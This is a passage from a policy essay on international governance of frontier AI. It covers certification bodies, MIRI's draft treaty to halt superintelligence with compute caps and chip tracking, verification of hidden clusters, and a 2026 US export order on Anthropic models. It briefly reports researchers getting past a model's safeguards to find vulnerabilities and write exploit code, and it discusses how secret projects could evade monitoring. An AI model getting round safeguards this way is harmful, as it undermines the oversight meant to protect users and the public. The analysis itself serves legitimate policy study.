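| AI Safety Project | Carry out safety research on a large scale | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Access to companies' models; loss of researchers from leading labs |

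The IAIO is an Advanced AI Governance Organization. Ho and colleagues describe several degrees of monitoring that such a body might carry out. In the mildest, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. In the most intrusive, international inspectors look for large data centres and enter them. Certification lies between the two, because outsiders check the regulator, which checks the company. Ho and colleagues warn that more intrusive monitoring is harder to agree on.

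The middle position is weak when a state doesn't want to enforce the standards. If the Canadian government wanted Northlight to train a forbidden model in secret, the auditors might find good laws and well-trained staff but miss the project. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could track who owns advanced chips and where they are, which would let it compare a state's reports with an independent record. That would help, but it would also bring the IAIO closer to inspecting companies itself.

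The other models could support certification. A scientific commission could supply evidence for the standards, and a collaborative could offer access to advanced AI as a reward for joining. A state like Varland, with few exports to lose, might respond better to that offer than to a threat.

### How wide the mandate should be

Trager and colleagues designed their system with frontier models in mind but thought it could cover harms from algorithmic bias to threats to public safety. Bias probably doesn't need a world standard, since a government can usually test and ban biased hiring software by itself. There is a much stronger case for a world standard on AI that could help someone make a pathogen.

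The authors expect states to share tests for bias fairly easily, because the tests reveal little about how a company builds its models. Some tests for dangerous abilities are just as harmless to share, but others require knowledge of the latest methods, which governments will hesitate to hand over. So cooperation may be easiest on some of the subjects where a global standard is least necessary. The authors suggest that a state could recommend a standard without explaining the secret discovery behind it, though other states would then have less reason to accept it.

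Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* would limit the organisation to catastrophic risks from advanced AI. It would leave out privacy, bias and market regulation, on which she thinks governments cannot yet agree. A short charter would require transparency, non-malicious use and minimal safety standards, but groups such as the European Union could adopt stricter rules among themselves.

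Bayer proposes an organisation with a narrower mandate than the IAIO's but more direct power. Many customers reach a frontier model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to a model on the developer's computers. Bayer would have the organisation register or license the APIs of high-risk models. If a provider broke the rules, the organisation could remove it from the register or revoke its access keys. A rapid-response unit could meet within hours. Part of enforcement would therefore be international, whereas Trager and colleagues would keep it national.

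She concedes that developers could use unregistered APIs or run models inside closed systems. Her register would also do little about a model that people can download and run themselves. She wants the organisation to start modestly but suggests that it could later add branches for ethics, human rights and data governance. That might deter a government worried about competence creep from joining.

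Jianyun Huang argues for a much broader organisation in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026). He starts from China's July 2025 proposal for an international AI organisation and recommends a treaty body that would set binding standards on safety, transparency and algorithmic accountability. It would also run a technology transfer fund and a shared pool of computing power. He would begin with a general treaty and add protocols as states agreed on them. The wider programme could attract states that want access to AI more than they fear it, but each part would need its own justification under the two tests. For example, a government may need outside computing power but not a global rule on how its courts use algorithms.

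### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

In September 2026 a group of governments asked for something close to this division of work. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had given his reason a few days earlier. If three heads of arms companies had said that they were losing control of their products, he told the news agency NTB, governments would have stepped in, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). On 21 September he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published an appeal with other leaders. The text appears in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and makes three demands, each addressed to a different level:

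- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and consider founding an international body that could set standards, make verification possible and bring governments together when models reach certain levels of ability.

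The leaders did not say who would make testing mandatory. A company cannot impose a legal duty on itself, so in practice the demand on companies depends on national law. The proposed institution could call governments together when a model crossed a threshold, but the text gives it no authority to stop the model. The leaders also did not mention certificates or trade restrictions, which would give the IAIO's standards their force. Their wording would equally suit a certifying body, a forum that only publishes standards, or an early step towards treaty limits on training.

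Tasavallan presidentti's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) reported 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch. They included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. A day later the number of countries had risen to 21, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). By October it was more than 30, according to Komaitis.

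The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Britain, France, Japan or India at that stage. Some of these governments preferred other routes. France launched the Paris Call seven weeks later. Stanciuc reported that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. On 12 November Britain and Norway agreed to cooperate more closely on AI, including its international governance, in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

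By early December, there was no clear sign that UN member states had taken up the idea of a new institution. They argued instead about the forums the UN already had. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance on 25 November by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected. The draft came from Russia and supports the UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). In Vesti's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ* (2026), a Russian diplomat presented the vote as a victory over Western resistance.

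The panel resembles what Ho and colleagues call a Commission on Frontier AI, and neither it nor the Dialogue audits states. The vote is therefore weak evidence about support for binding standards. But it suggests that governments that want more international control of AI, as many European ones do, will not back every UN text on the subject.

### Trade restrictions without the main producers

The absence of the United States and China matters more for certification than for most forms of cooperation, because certification works through trade. If a large chip producer stayed outside the system, Varland could buy from it. If the best models came from an uncertified state, certified states would have to refuse them, which would harm their own companies and hospitals.

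The signatories of the September Call also have far less weight in the industry. Five of the first signatories (Australia, Canada, Finland, Germany and Singapore) accounted for about 8 per cent of private AI investment across fifteen countries in 2022, against about 70 per cent for the United States and China, according to figures that Trager and colleagues reproduce. The figures are old and measure investment, not sales, but the gap makes a threat to shut out American models hard to believe.

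States could damage the scheme as much by leaving it as by never joining. Under the stronger version, a large market that left would lose its certificate, and the remaining members would have to cut off trade with it or weaken their own laws. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that a few such departures could lead to others, reducing the scheme to its weaker form or ending it.

Defenders of certification can reply that buyers have power too. American technology companies changed their privacy policies to keep access to European customers, and a common standard backed by a large market might affect AI developers in the same way. However, Huang finds that the European Union's AI law has not yet had the international influence its supporters hoped for. Some signatories also control important supplies. Ho and colleagues note, for instance, that the Netherlands has joined the United States and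 Japan in restricting exports of chips or chipmaking equipment.

A small group of states could also start and let others join later. Trager and colleagues think reluctant states might be readier to accept a broad agreement if they expected a club to form without them. Ho and colleagues are less sure, because states that had no part in writing the rules may be harder to recruit.

The design has some appeal for the United States, because American regulators would keep control of American developers and no foreign inspector would need to see a model. The United States could also run its own checks on other states, as its aviation regulator already does alongside the international audits. The design addresses the national security objection, but not that of Kratsios, who rejects global governance as such. A future administration with different views could join without changing the American review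 system much.

Companies could evade trade restrictions even if every state joined. Customs officers can stop a crate of chips, but they cannot easily tell whether a factory abroad used an uncertified model to design a product. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that determined states can steal models. Enforcement will also become harder as training costs fall. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in four years, when many more companies could train it with chips they already owned. Trade restrictions would therefore work best in the first few years after a new ability appears, when regulators know least about it.

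### When a minimum becomes a ceiling

Another worry is that a global minimum could weaken protection in the states that join. Suppose Germany would require ten safety tests, Canada eight and another member only four. If the body decides by consensus, the minimum will probably be close to four. Developers can then tell the German government that they already meet the world standard and that six more tests would drive investment elsewhere. The minimum then acts as a ceiling, and Germany may require fewer tests than it would have alone.

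Existing rules show how this pressure could take legal form. Members of the International Electrotechnical Commission's certification systems may not repeat one another's tests, which prevents governments from using extra tests to keep out foreign goods. The world trade agreement on technical barriers also relies heavily on international standards, so a country that demanded more than those standards might have to justify doing so.

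In reply, Bayer would let regions adopt stricter rules on top of the common ones, and Trager and colleagues would likewise let clubs of allied states go further. Aviation offers some support for this, since many countries treat the international standards as a baseline and ask more of foreign airlines. In 2015, after a Russian airliner crashed in the Sinai desert, Britain stopped flights to and from the Egyptian airport the plane had left. It did not have to wait for an international body to find Egypt at fault.

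Whether states keep the same freedom under an AI agreement depends on what they promise each other. If they promise only to refuse products from uncertified states, each can still set further conditions for products from certified ones. But if they also promise to admit any product from a certified state, none can require imports to meet more than the minimum standard. For exports, Trager and colleagues treat a certificate as necessary but not sufficient. A state that wanted to protect its stricter rules would need the same wording for imports.

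The political pressure would remain, because companies already threaten to leave and no treaty clause can stop them from making that threat. But a common minimum limits what they can gain by moving. Northlight could leave Germany for a state that required four tests, but if it moved to one that required none, it could not sell to certified markets. The minimum also has to keep up with the technology. Ho and colleagues observe that models at the frontier one year are outdated the next, while international standard-setting is usually slow. A ceiling that was reasonable when governments agreed on it could therefore soon be far too low.

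## The view that a global body should directly control the most dangerous AI development

Certification offers little protection against a government that wants a forbidden model for itself. Some researchers therefore propose that a global body approve or reject the most dangerous AI projects itself, and monitor the computers that could run them.

Supporters of this view worry mainly about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. They fear that its developers could lose control of it and that everyone could die as a result. If they are right, no government, even the strongest, can protect its people alone. A Kenyan law, for example, cannot prevent a mistake in California or Shenzhen. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that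 if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but let others continue, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

On this view, superintelligence passes the insufficiency test, but that is no reason to move other decisions about AI, such as those on medical chatbots, to a global body. The argument requires believing that superintelligence is possible and dangerous, but not being certain of it. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt. The added-value test is harder to pass, because a global body would do better than states only if it could discover a secret project in time to stop it.

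### The division of atomic work in 1946

The American government considered a similar division of authority after the Second World War. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired a committee on the control of atomic energy, and David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, led its board of consultants. They set out their plan in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

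*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposes that an international Atomic Development Authority do the dangerous atomic work itself, and that nations lose the legal right to do it. If nations did this work under inspection, they would still be rivals, and the report concludes that this rivalry makes inspection "unworkable as a sole means of control". Under the proposal, a national uranium mine would be a violation whatever its owner intended.

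The consultants called an activity dangerous if it helped solve one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, and turning these into a weapon. The Authority would therefore control uranium mining and enrichment, plutonium production and research on atomic explosives. Nations and companies could use radioactive tracers in medicine and run small research reactors. With some supervision, they could also run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which was hard to use in a bomb. If a nation diverted the fuel from one such station, the consultants thought it might need two or three years to make a few weapons, which would give other nations time to respond.

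The consultants also explained why the Authority should not control everything. A complete monopoly "would be hard to live under", and resentment of it could reduce support for the Authority's security work. Open competition in the safe fields would keep the Authority's experts in touch with outsiders and discourage "bureaucratic inbreeding". They expected the Authority's own plants to produce about half of atomic power, with the other half open to nations and companies.

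President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Before presenting it, Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that permanent members of the Security Council should not be able to veto that punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system of control was working. The Soviet Union, which did not yet have a bomb, wanted governments to ban and destroy existing weapons first. It also refused to give up its veto, and its opposition at the United Nations ended the plan.

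The original version might have failed too, since Stalin was already trying to build a bomb. But an agreement on AI would face the same two disputes. The leading state would have to decide when to give up its lead, and the members would need a way to deal with a violation by a great power.

### A draft agreement to halt superintelligence

People proposed applying this approach to AI soon after the first powerful chatbots appeared. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, have since written the most detailed version. Their 15-article draft would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely, which might take decades.

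Article III gives the main decisions to an Executive Council, whose members would at first be the United States and China. Both would have to agree before it could act. A Coalition Technical Body, led by a director-general, would do the daily work, and either Council member could veto its decisions. An earlier draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, proposed a more conventional international agency. Its council of 15 states, ten of them elected, would have decided most questions by majority vote.

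Articles II and IV set compute thresholds for training. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the same limits as the 2025 text:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | No report or approval needed |
| Training with more than 10²² operations | Advance report, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Prohibited |
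| Any training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |

The Technical Body could allow exceptions, for example for medical AI or self-driving cars. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the upper limit. People could go on using such models but could not train them much further. The proposed limit is low because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods will get more out of the same computation.

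Article V covers any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would have to move all such groups into declared facilities and give the Technical Body a register of their location, type, number and connections. The state would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Article VI extends the tracking to factories, so that new chips go straight to declared facilities.

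The 16-chip limit fits the limits on training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at a realistic but optimistic speed, would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years for 10²⁴. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore train a small model but would find it impractical to train a forbidden one.

Under Article VII, states would accept continuous checks at declared facilities. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off. For suspicious sites elsewhere, Article X provides challenge inspections at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 a year in each country. But the Council must approve each one by consensus, so China could block an inspection in China and the United States one in the United States. The draft keeps the kind of veto that Baruch wanted to remove. It relies on each power's intelligence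 agencies to make up for this, and requires the Technical Body to share everything it learns with both powers.

### What states would still decide

Under the draft, each state would write its own criminal law, run its own enforcement agency and punish its own companies and researchers. A state could allow any use of existing models that did not advance superintelligence, and its developers could train small models without seeking approval. The draft also permits research on specific applications, such as drug discovery. It does not regulate privacy, bias, liability or AI in schools, so authority over those issues would stay where it is now.

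States would also remain responsible for enforcing the agreement against one another. If there was credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, Article XII would let any member respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks or military strikes on the facilities. The Council would review each strike afterwards. The Technical Body's own strongest powers are for urgent cases. It could pause a worrying training run, and its director-general could immediately change the computation limits for up to 30 days.

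This gives a global body less power than the 1946 plan did, and gives two governments more. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a model with 5 × 10²² operations would need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors. The Council could amend the agreement without the other members' consent, which is hard to reconcile with the rule of conferral. A state that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and could still face military action. A member could leave only after 12 months' notice, and would first have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips.

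Scher and colleagues argue that the two-power Council is realistic because no agreement could work without the United States and China. They also allow for more members later. A small Council can also act quickly. These are good reasons to give both countries a large role, but they do not justify denying other countries a vote on changes to the rules.

### Joint development projects

The Atomic Development Authority would have both run and policed reactors, but the Technical Body would not build advanced AI. Other proposals are closer to the 1946 plan because countries would develop advanced AI together. Scher and colleagues cite a proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium, which alone would be allowed to develop the most advanced systems. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. The review *International AI Institutions*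 treats joint research and the enforcement of restrictions as separate models, but raises the possibility of a body that combines two mandates, as the IAEA does.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* suggests a narrower partnership modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which governments jointly built a communications satellite system. The core members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries essential to the chip supply chain, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The author calls this a best guess and is not confident about every part.

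A joint project could offer members a share of the technology in return for giving up their own efforts, while a ban offers them mainly safety. It would also employ people who understood the newest methods. The 1946 consultants wanted their Authority to do research to gain this kind of expertise, which they thought it needed to detect the misuse of atomic energy. But Forethought's core group does not include China. If China saw the project as a rival alliance, it would have more reason to speed up its own work, and the project would worsen the race that a global body is supposed to end.

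A joint project could also follow a ban. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the halt once they had, among other things, a cautious development project under global monitoring.

### What verification would have to show

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide verification into three tasks. Inspectors have to show that chips in declared facilities do only permitted work, that new chips go to such facilities, and that no large group of chips remains hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that most effort had gone into watching declared facilities.

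Scher and colleagues consider that task achievable. Inspectors could combine cameras, measurements of electricity use and network traffic, and reruns of the work an operator had declared. Training needs faster connections between chips than ordinary use of a finished model does, so slower cables could prevent training while still allowing ordinary use. If doubts remained, inspectors could watch the operator cut the power. Checks built into the chips would be less intrusive, but they think reliable ones are still two to five years away.

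Tracking new chips looks feasible too, because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the necessary high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. As a last resort, governments could stop production.

Finding chips that already exist is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which used public sources to identify the facilities that hold 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and the companies that own about 78 per cent. Governments could do better with sales records, informants and inspections, and Epoch AI was looking only for large sites. But satellites reliably find only data centres with roughly 10,000 H100s or more, over 600 times the draft agreement's limit of 16 chips. A data centre a tenth of that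 size could reach the upper training limit in less than two weeks. Scher and colleagues admit that their 16-chip limit would be challenging to enforce.

A ban on research would be harder still to verify, because a new idea may exist only in a few people's heads. Scher and colleagues would restrict work on more efficient training, on training across scattered sites and on better AI chips. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. That is few enough to make the task conceivable. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that who does the checking affects both political support and the risk of leaks. A government might accept questions from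 a neutral expert that it would not accept from a rival's officials.

A global body could probably add a good deal by monitoring known data centres and chip factories. There is much less reason to think it could rule out a small secret project, and doing so becomes harder as dangerous models need fewer chips.

### Whether rivals would keep to a pause

Even good inspections would not help if countries benefited from cheating. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a mathematical model of a leading country and a follower to reach the more limited conclusion that cooperation can last as long as, for each country, the benefits of the agreement outweigh the burden of the monitoring needed to deter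 cheating. But computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a secret project would need less time to reach the frontier, and the other side would have less time to respond.

In Gan's example, cooperation is sustainable for 18.9 months. If both countries also do the same amount of verified safety research, this rises to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. The exact numbers depend on the example's assumptions, but they suggest that cheaper verification could give governments about as much time as many of them need to negotiate a treaty. Even so, these periods are far shorter than the decades that Scher and colleagues have in mind. The draft agreement is meant to avoid this limit by tracking new chips and letting the Council cap their production.

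Political interest has grown since Scher and colleagues wrote that neither country was worried enough to agree to a halt. In September 2026, the American senator Sanders (2026) called for a treaty with China to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. On 20 November, President Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). Days earlier, the Chinese Communist Party's journal *Qiushi* had published a warning that AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival, though it did not call for a slowdown. Guardrails could also mean much less than a ban.

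### The line between dangerous and safe AI moves

The strict division of authority makes sense only if people can tell dangerous work from safe work. The 1946 consultants knew that their line between the two "will not stay fixed", because new methods might make denatured fuel usable in bombs. They thought no agency deserved confidence unless it could keep re-examining the line.

The line in AI moves much faster. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model would take 16 H100s two years to train today. After a year of threefold progress it would take them eight months, and after a year of sixtyfold progress about twelve days. If progress continued, home computers would eventually be powerful enough to train such a model, and Scher and colleagues do not think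 governments should monitor those.

They reply that the agreement would slow the movement by restricting research, and that the Technical Body could keep up with what remained. It would test the capabilities of models that developers trained within the limits, and lower the limits if necessary. But this weakens the claim that the global body would control only a small, well-defined activity. Each reduction would bring more computers, companies and universities under its control. The Body could also redefine which research is restricted, subject only to American and Chinese vetoes.

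Barnett argues that this is a reason to act early, before governments need more intrusive controls. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it, so once a dangerous model exists, governments have to watch how people use chips as well as how they train models. They also cannot prove to each other that they have deleted every copy, because even the largest downloadable models take up only about a terabyte.

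AI that can do AI research raises the same problem, because it would make restrictions on human researchers much less effective. Developers are openly trying to build it. The Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. If that is no longer true, the agreement they propose would need stricter controls on models that people already use.

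### Control as a danger in itself

Critics also fear the power such a system would create. A government could use chip registers and interviews with researchers to watch its opponents, or justify an attack on a rival's industry as protection against superintelligence. Whoever controlled the only advanced AI might become impossible to remove.

Scher and colleagues accept that authoritarian governments could abuse parts of their agreement. They argue that the present course is worse, because a private company may build superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it, whereas nobody would have superintelligence under their agreement. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research, and that narrow powers, shared control and transparency could reduce abuse.

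This reply is fairly convincing about superintelligence but less convincing about the controls, which would apply from the first day and might last for decades. Two governments would hold most of the power, and neither could be outvoted. Their rivalry might restrain them when their interests differed, but it would not protect a third country when they agreed.

A joint development project cannot give the same answer, because it would create the technology that the ban is meant to stop anyone from having. Its supporters can argue that several governments would watch each other more closely than one company's directors would. That depends on whether any member could take control of the computers or copy the model, which depends partly on where the project kept them. If the data centres were in Texas, the United States could use its police and soldiers to seize them, however the other members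 voted.

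## The view that global authority must include all states and support the weaker ones

Under a council of two powers, other countries would have to accept whatever the two agreed. Most countries already have little influence over the AI their people use. Some governments and writers therefore argue that a global authority must include every state and help those that lack the means to govern AI themselves. They say that leaving decisions to states does little for a state that has no frontier developer, few people able to test a model, and no say over the foreign companies that supply its hospitals and banks.

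Supporters of this view want weaker states to have votes and resources. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "Every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked there for broader access to advanced models and computing power, according to Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026).

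A state could be included in global decisions without getting support, or the reverse. A seat on a standards committee would give Laos a vote but not the experts to judge whether a proposed test for hacking ability works. Free access to a model would give it a useful tool but no influence over an owner who decided to withdraw access.

### The duty to help

Catholic teaching has long joined subsidiarity to a duty to help, and Pope Leo XIV discussed the principle in his May 2026 encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. The second chapter covers subsidiarity, and the third covers the governance of AI, including private companies that hold power once held by states.

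The European version of subsidiarity does not cover AI developers, but the Catholic version can treat a company as the larger association and a government as the smaller one. If a developer's choices determine which AI tutors a small country's schools can use, the developer has in effect taken over part of the education ministry's work. Under the Catholic version, the developer then owes the ministry something in return, such as access for local evaluators.

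The duty to help also changes how the insufficiency test works. Suppose Togo cannot tell whether a medical chatbot gives safe advice in Ewe, one of its main languages. Under the insufficiency test alone, that failure is a reason to let a world agency decide. If the agency has a duty to help, it should first lend Togo testers or train Togolese ones. If that works, the decision can stay in Togo.

Help of this kind has limits. A ministry with a hundred good testers still cannot test a model that a foreign company refuses to show it, or keep a hospital's software running after a foreign government cuts off the supply. Solving these problems requires some authority over the company or its home state, so this view goes beyond development aid.

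### The American order on Anthropic's models

In June 2026, a decision in Washington cut off users worldwide. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had just released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was generally available, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defence against cyberattacks.

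On 12 June, three days after the release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The order applied to foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans.

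The order came after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could do the same, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if its tests were sound, the order kept foreigners from an ability they could easily find elsewhere.

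Americans got access back first. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored access for a group of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June he told the company that it no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government to widen access to Mythos 5 for partners in the US and abroad.

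Anthropic also promised the US government that it would give government evaluators earlier access to important new models, warn officials quickly about serious ways around its safeguards, and set aside computing power for government research. A ministry in Nairobi or Jakarta that had lost access gained no right to test the next model or to hear about its flaws.

Foreigners also had little chance to challenge the order. The government did not publish it, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called its breadth unprecedented. One customer with employees in Canada sued in an American court, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers under American law. Even if that argument succeeded, Congress, which Canadians do not elect, could change the law.

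A defender of state authority can reply that the United States was controlling exports by one of its own companies, as governments do with weapons makers. If the danger had been real, the order would have protected foreigners too, and a world agency might have acted more slowly. The interruption lasted less than three weeks and did not affect Anthropic's older models, so it is better evidence of dependence than of lasting harm.

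These are good reasons to let the home state act first in an emergency, but they do not justify denying other governments notice, reasons or a hearing afterwards. A global body could require all three without having the power to overturn the order. This would transfer much less authority than the third view's direct control of AI projects.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The United Nations already includes nearly every state. In August 2025 the General Assembly set the terms for two bodies on AI that governments had committed to in the Global Digital Compact of 2024. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. They write an annual report that may inform policy but not prescribe it.

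The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes the Dialogue's mandate as "to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned". It aims to support development and close digital divides. Neither body can set a binding standard, inspect a developer or make a government explain an order like the American one.

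The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. So many delegations had little time to negotiate in two days, and the main result was a summary by the co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia.

According to CADE, the summary records calls for more investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions. It also stresses that developing countries need the capacity to develop, shape and govern AI, not only access to it. The second meeting is due in New York in May 2027, ten months after the first. The American order began and ended within the month before the Geneva meeting, so an annual forum would have been too slow to help, even with the power to do so.

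The panel's work is closer to what Pius XI meant by help. A small government can use the annual report without paying for its own review of the science, and it may trust independent experts more than a company's salespeople. But a health ministry cannot learn from a general report whether a particular chatbot is safe for its patients. Checking this takes staff and money. In *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre asked for financing and measurable progress to back governments' commitments. Guterres said in Shanghai that the UN would soon propose a fund for AI development, and that more than 20 countries had joined a UN network for building AI skills and capacity.

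Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, is harsher on the UN. He thinks AI needs global regulation and that the UN should have provided it. But he argues that none of its current initiatives can lead to binding law, and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. In his view, this leaves room for newcomers to take over the role.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

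The newcomer he means is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed in July 2025. Representatives of 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

The organisation does not yet legally exist, because its agreement takes effect only after three states ratify it. On 10 November, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China had become the first of the then 38 founding members to ratify it.

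Any state may apply to join WAICO, but membership is far from universal. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the first 37 members, with 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Russia and South Africa. Ludovika, a Hungarian university's website, noted that the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia and every European Union member stayed out.

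Magliveras goes through the agreement article by article. WAICO will deal only with civilian AI. It is supposed to match members that need AI with members that can supply it, build skills, encourage open-source development, and coordinate national strategies, rules and technical standards. A council of all members will make decisions, by consensus if possible, and a secretariat will carry them out.

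WAICO's members will pay on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, which has a separate class for the least developed countries. The council may also consider each state's ability to pay. WAICO can accept money from companies and individuals if the council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. Poor states could therefore join cheaply, but a large donor might gain influence that is not visible in the formal rules.

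None of these functions includes inspecting a developer or ordering a company to keep supplying a customer. Magliveras suggests WAICO could adopt binding principles without a further treaty, though that is a prediction about how members will use the agreement. Commentators at CEIAS, a Central European think tank on Asia, suggest it may be a mistake to see WAICO mainly as a norm-setting body, and say China's bid for leadership has so far been more aspirational than impactful.

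The practical help may matter more to many members. According to Caixin Global, China promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years and said it would set up its AI system for weather warnings in 30 countries. If the places went only to the 37 founding members other than China, each would get about 27 a year. Those trainees could staff a small testing office in Lesotho within a year or two, if the courses were long enough and taught evaluation, but they would make much less difference in Indonesia.

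Officials who train on Chinese models may also go on to buy them and write rules that suit those models. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, leaves open whether WAICO will bring real pluralism or spread Chinese-led standards. A state that moved all its services from American to Chinese models would still depend on a foreign government, but being able to credibly threaten a switch gives it more bargaining power with both countries. WAICO could therefore help its members even if China dominates it.

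### Pooling by middle-sized states

Middle-sized states could reduce their dependence by building models together. Unlike Ho and colleagues' Frontier AI Collaborative, such a project could start with a few willing governments and would not need a world body.

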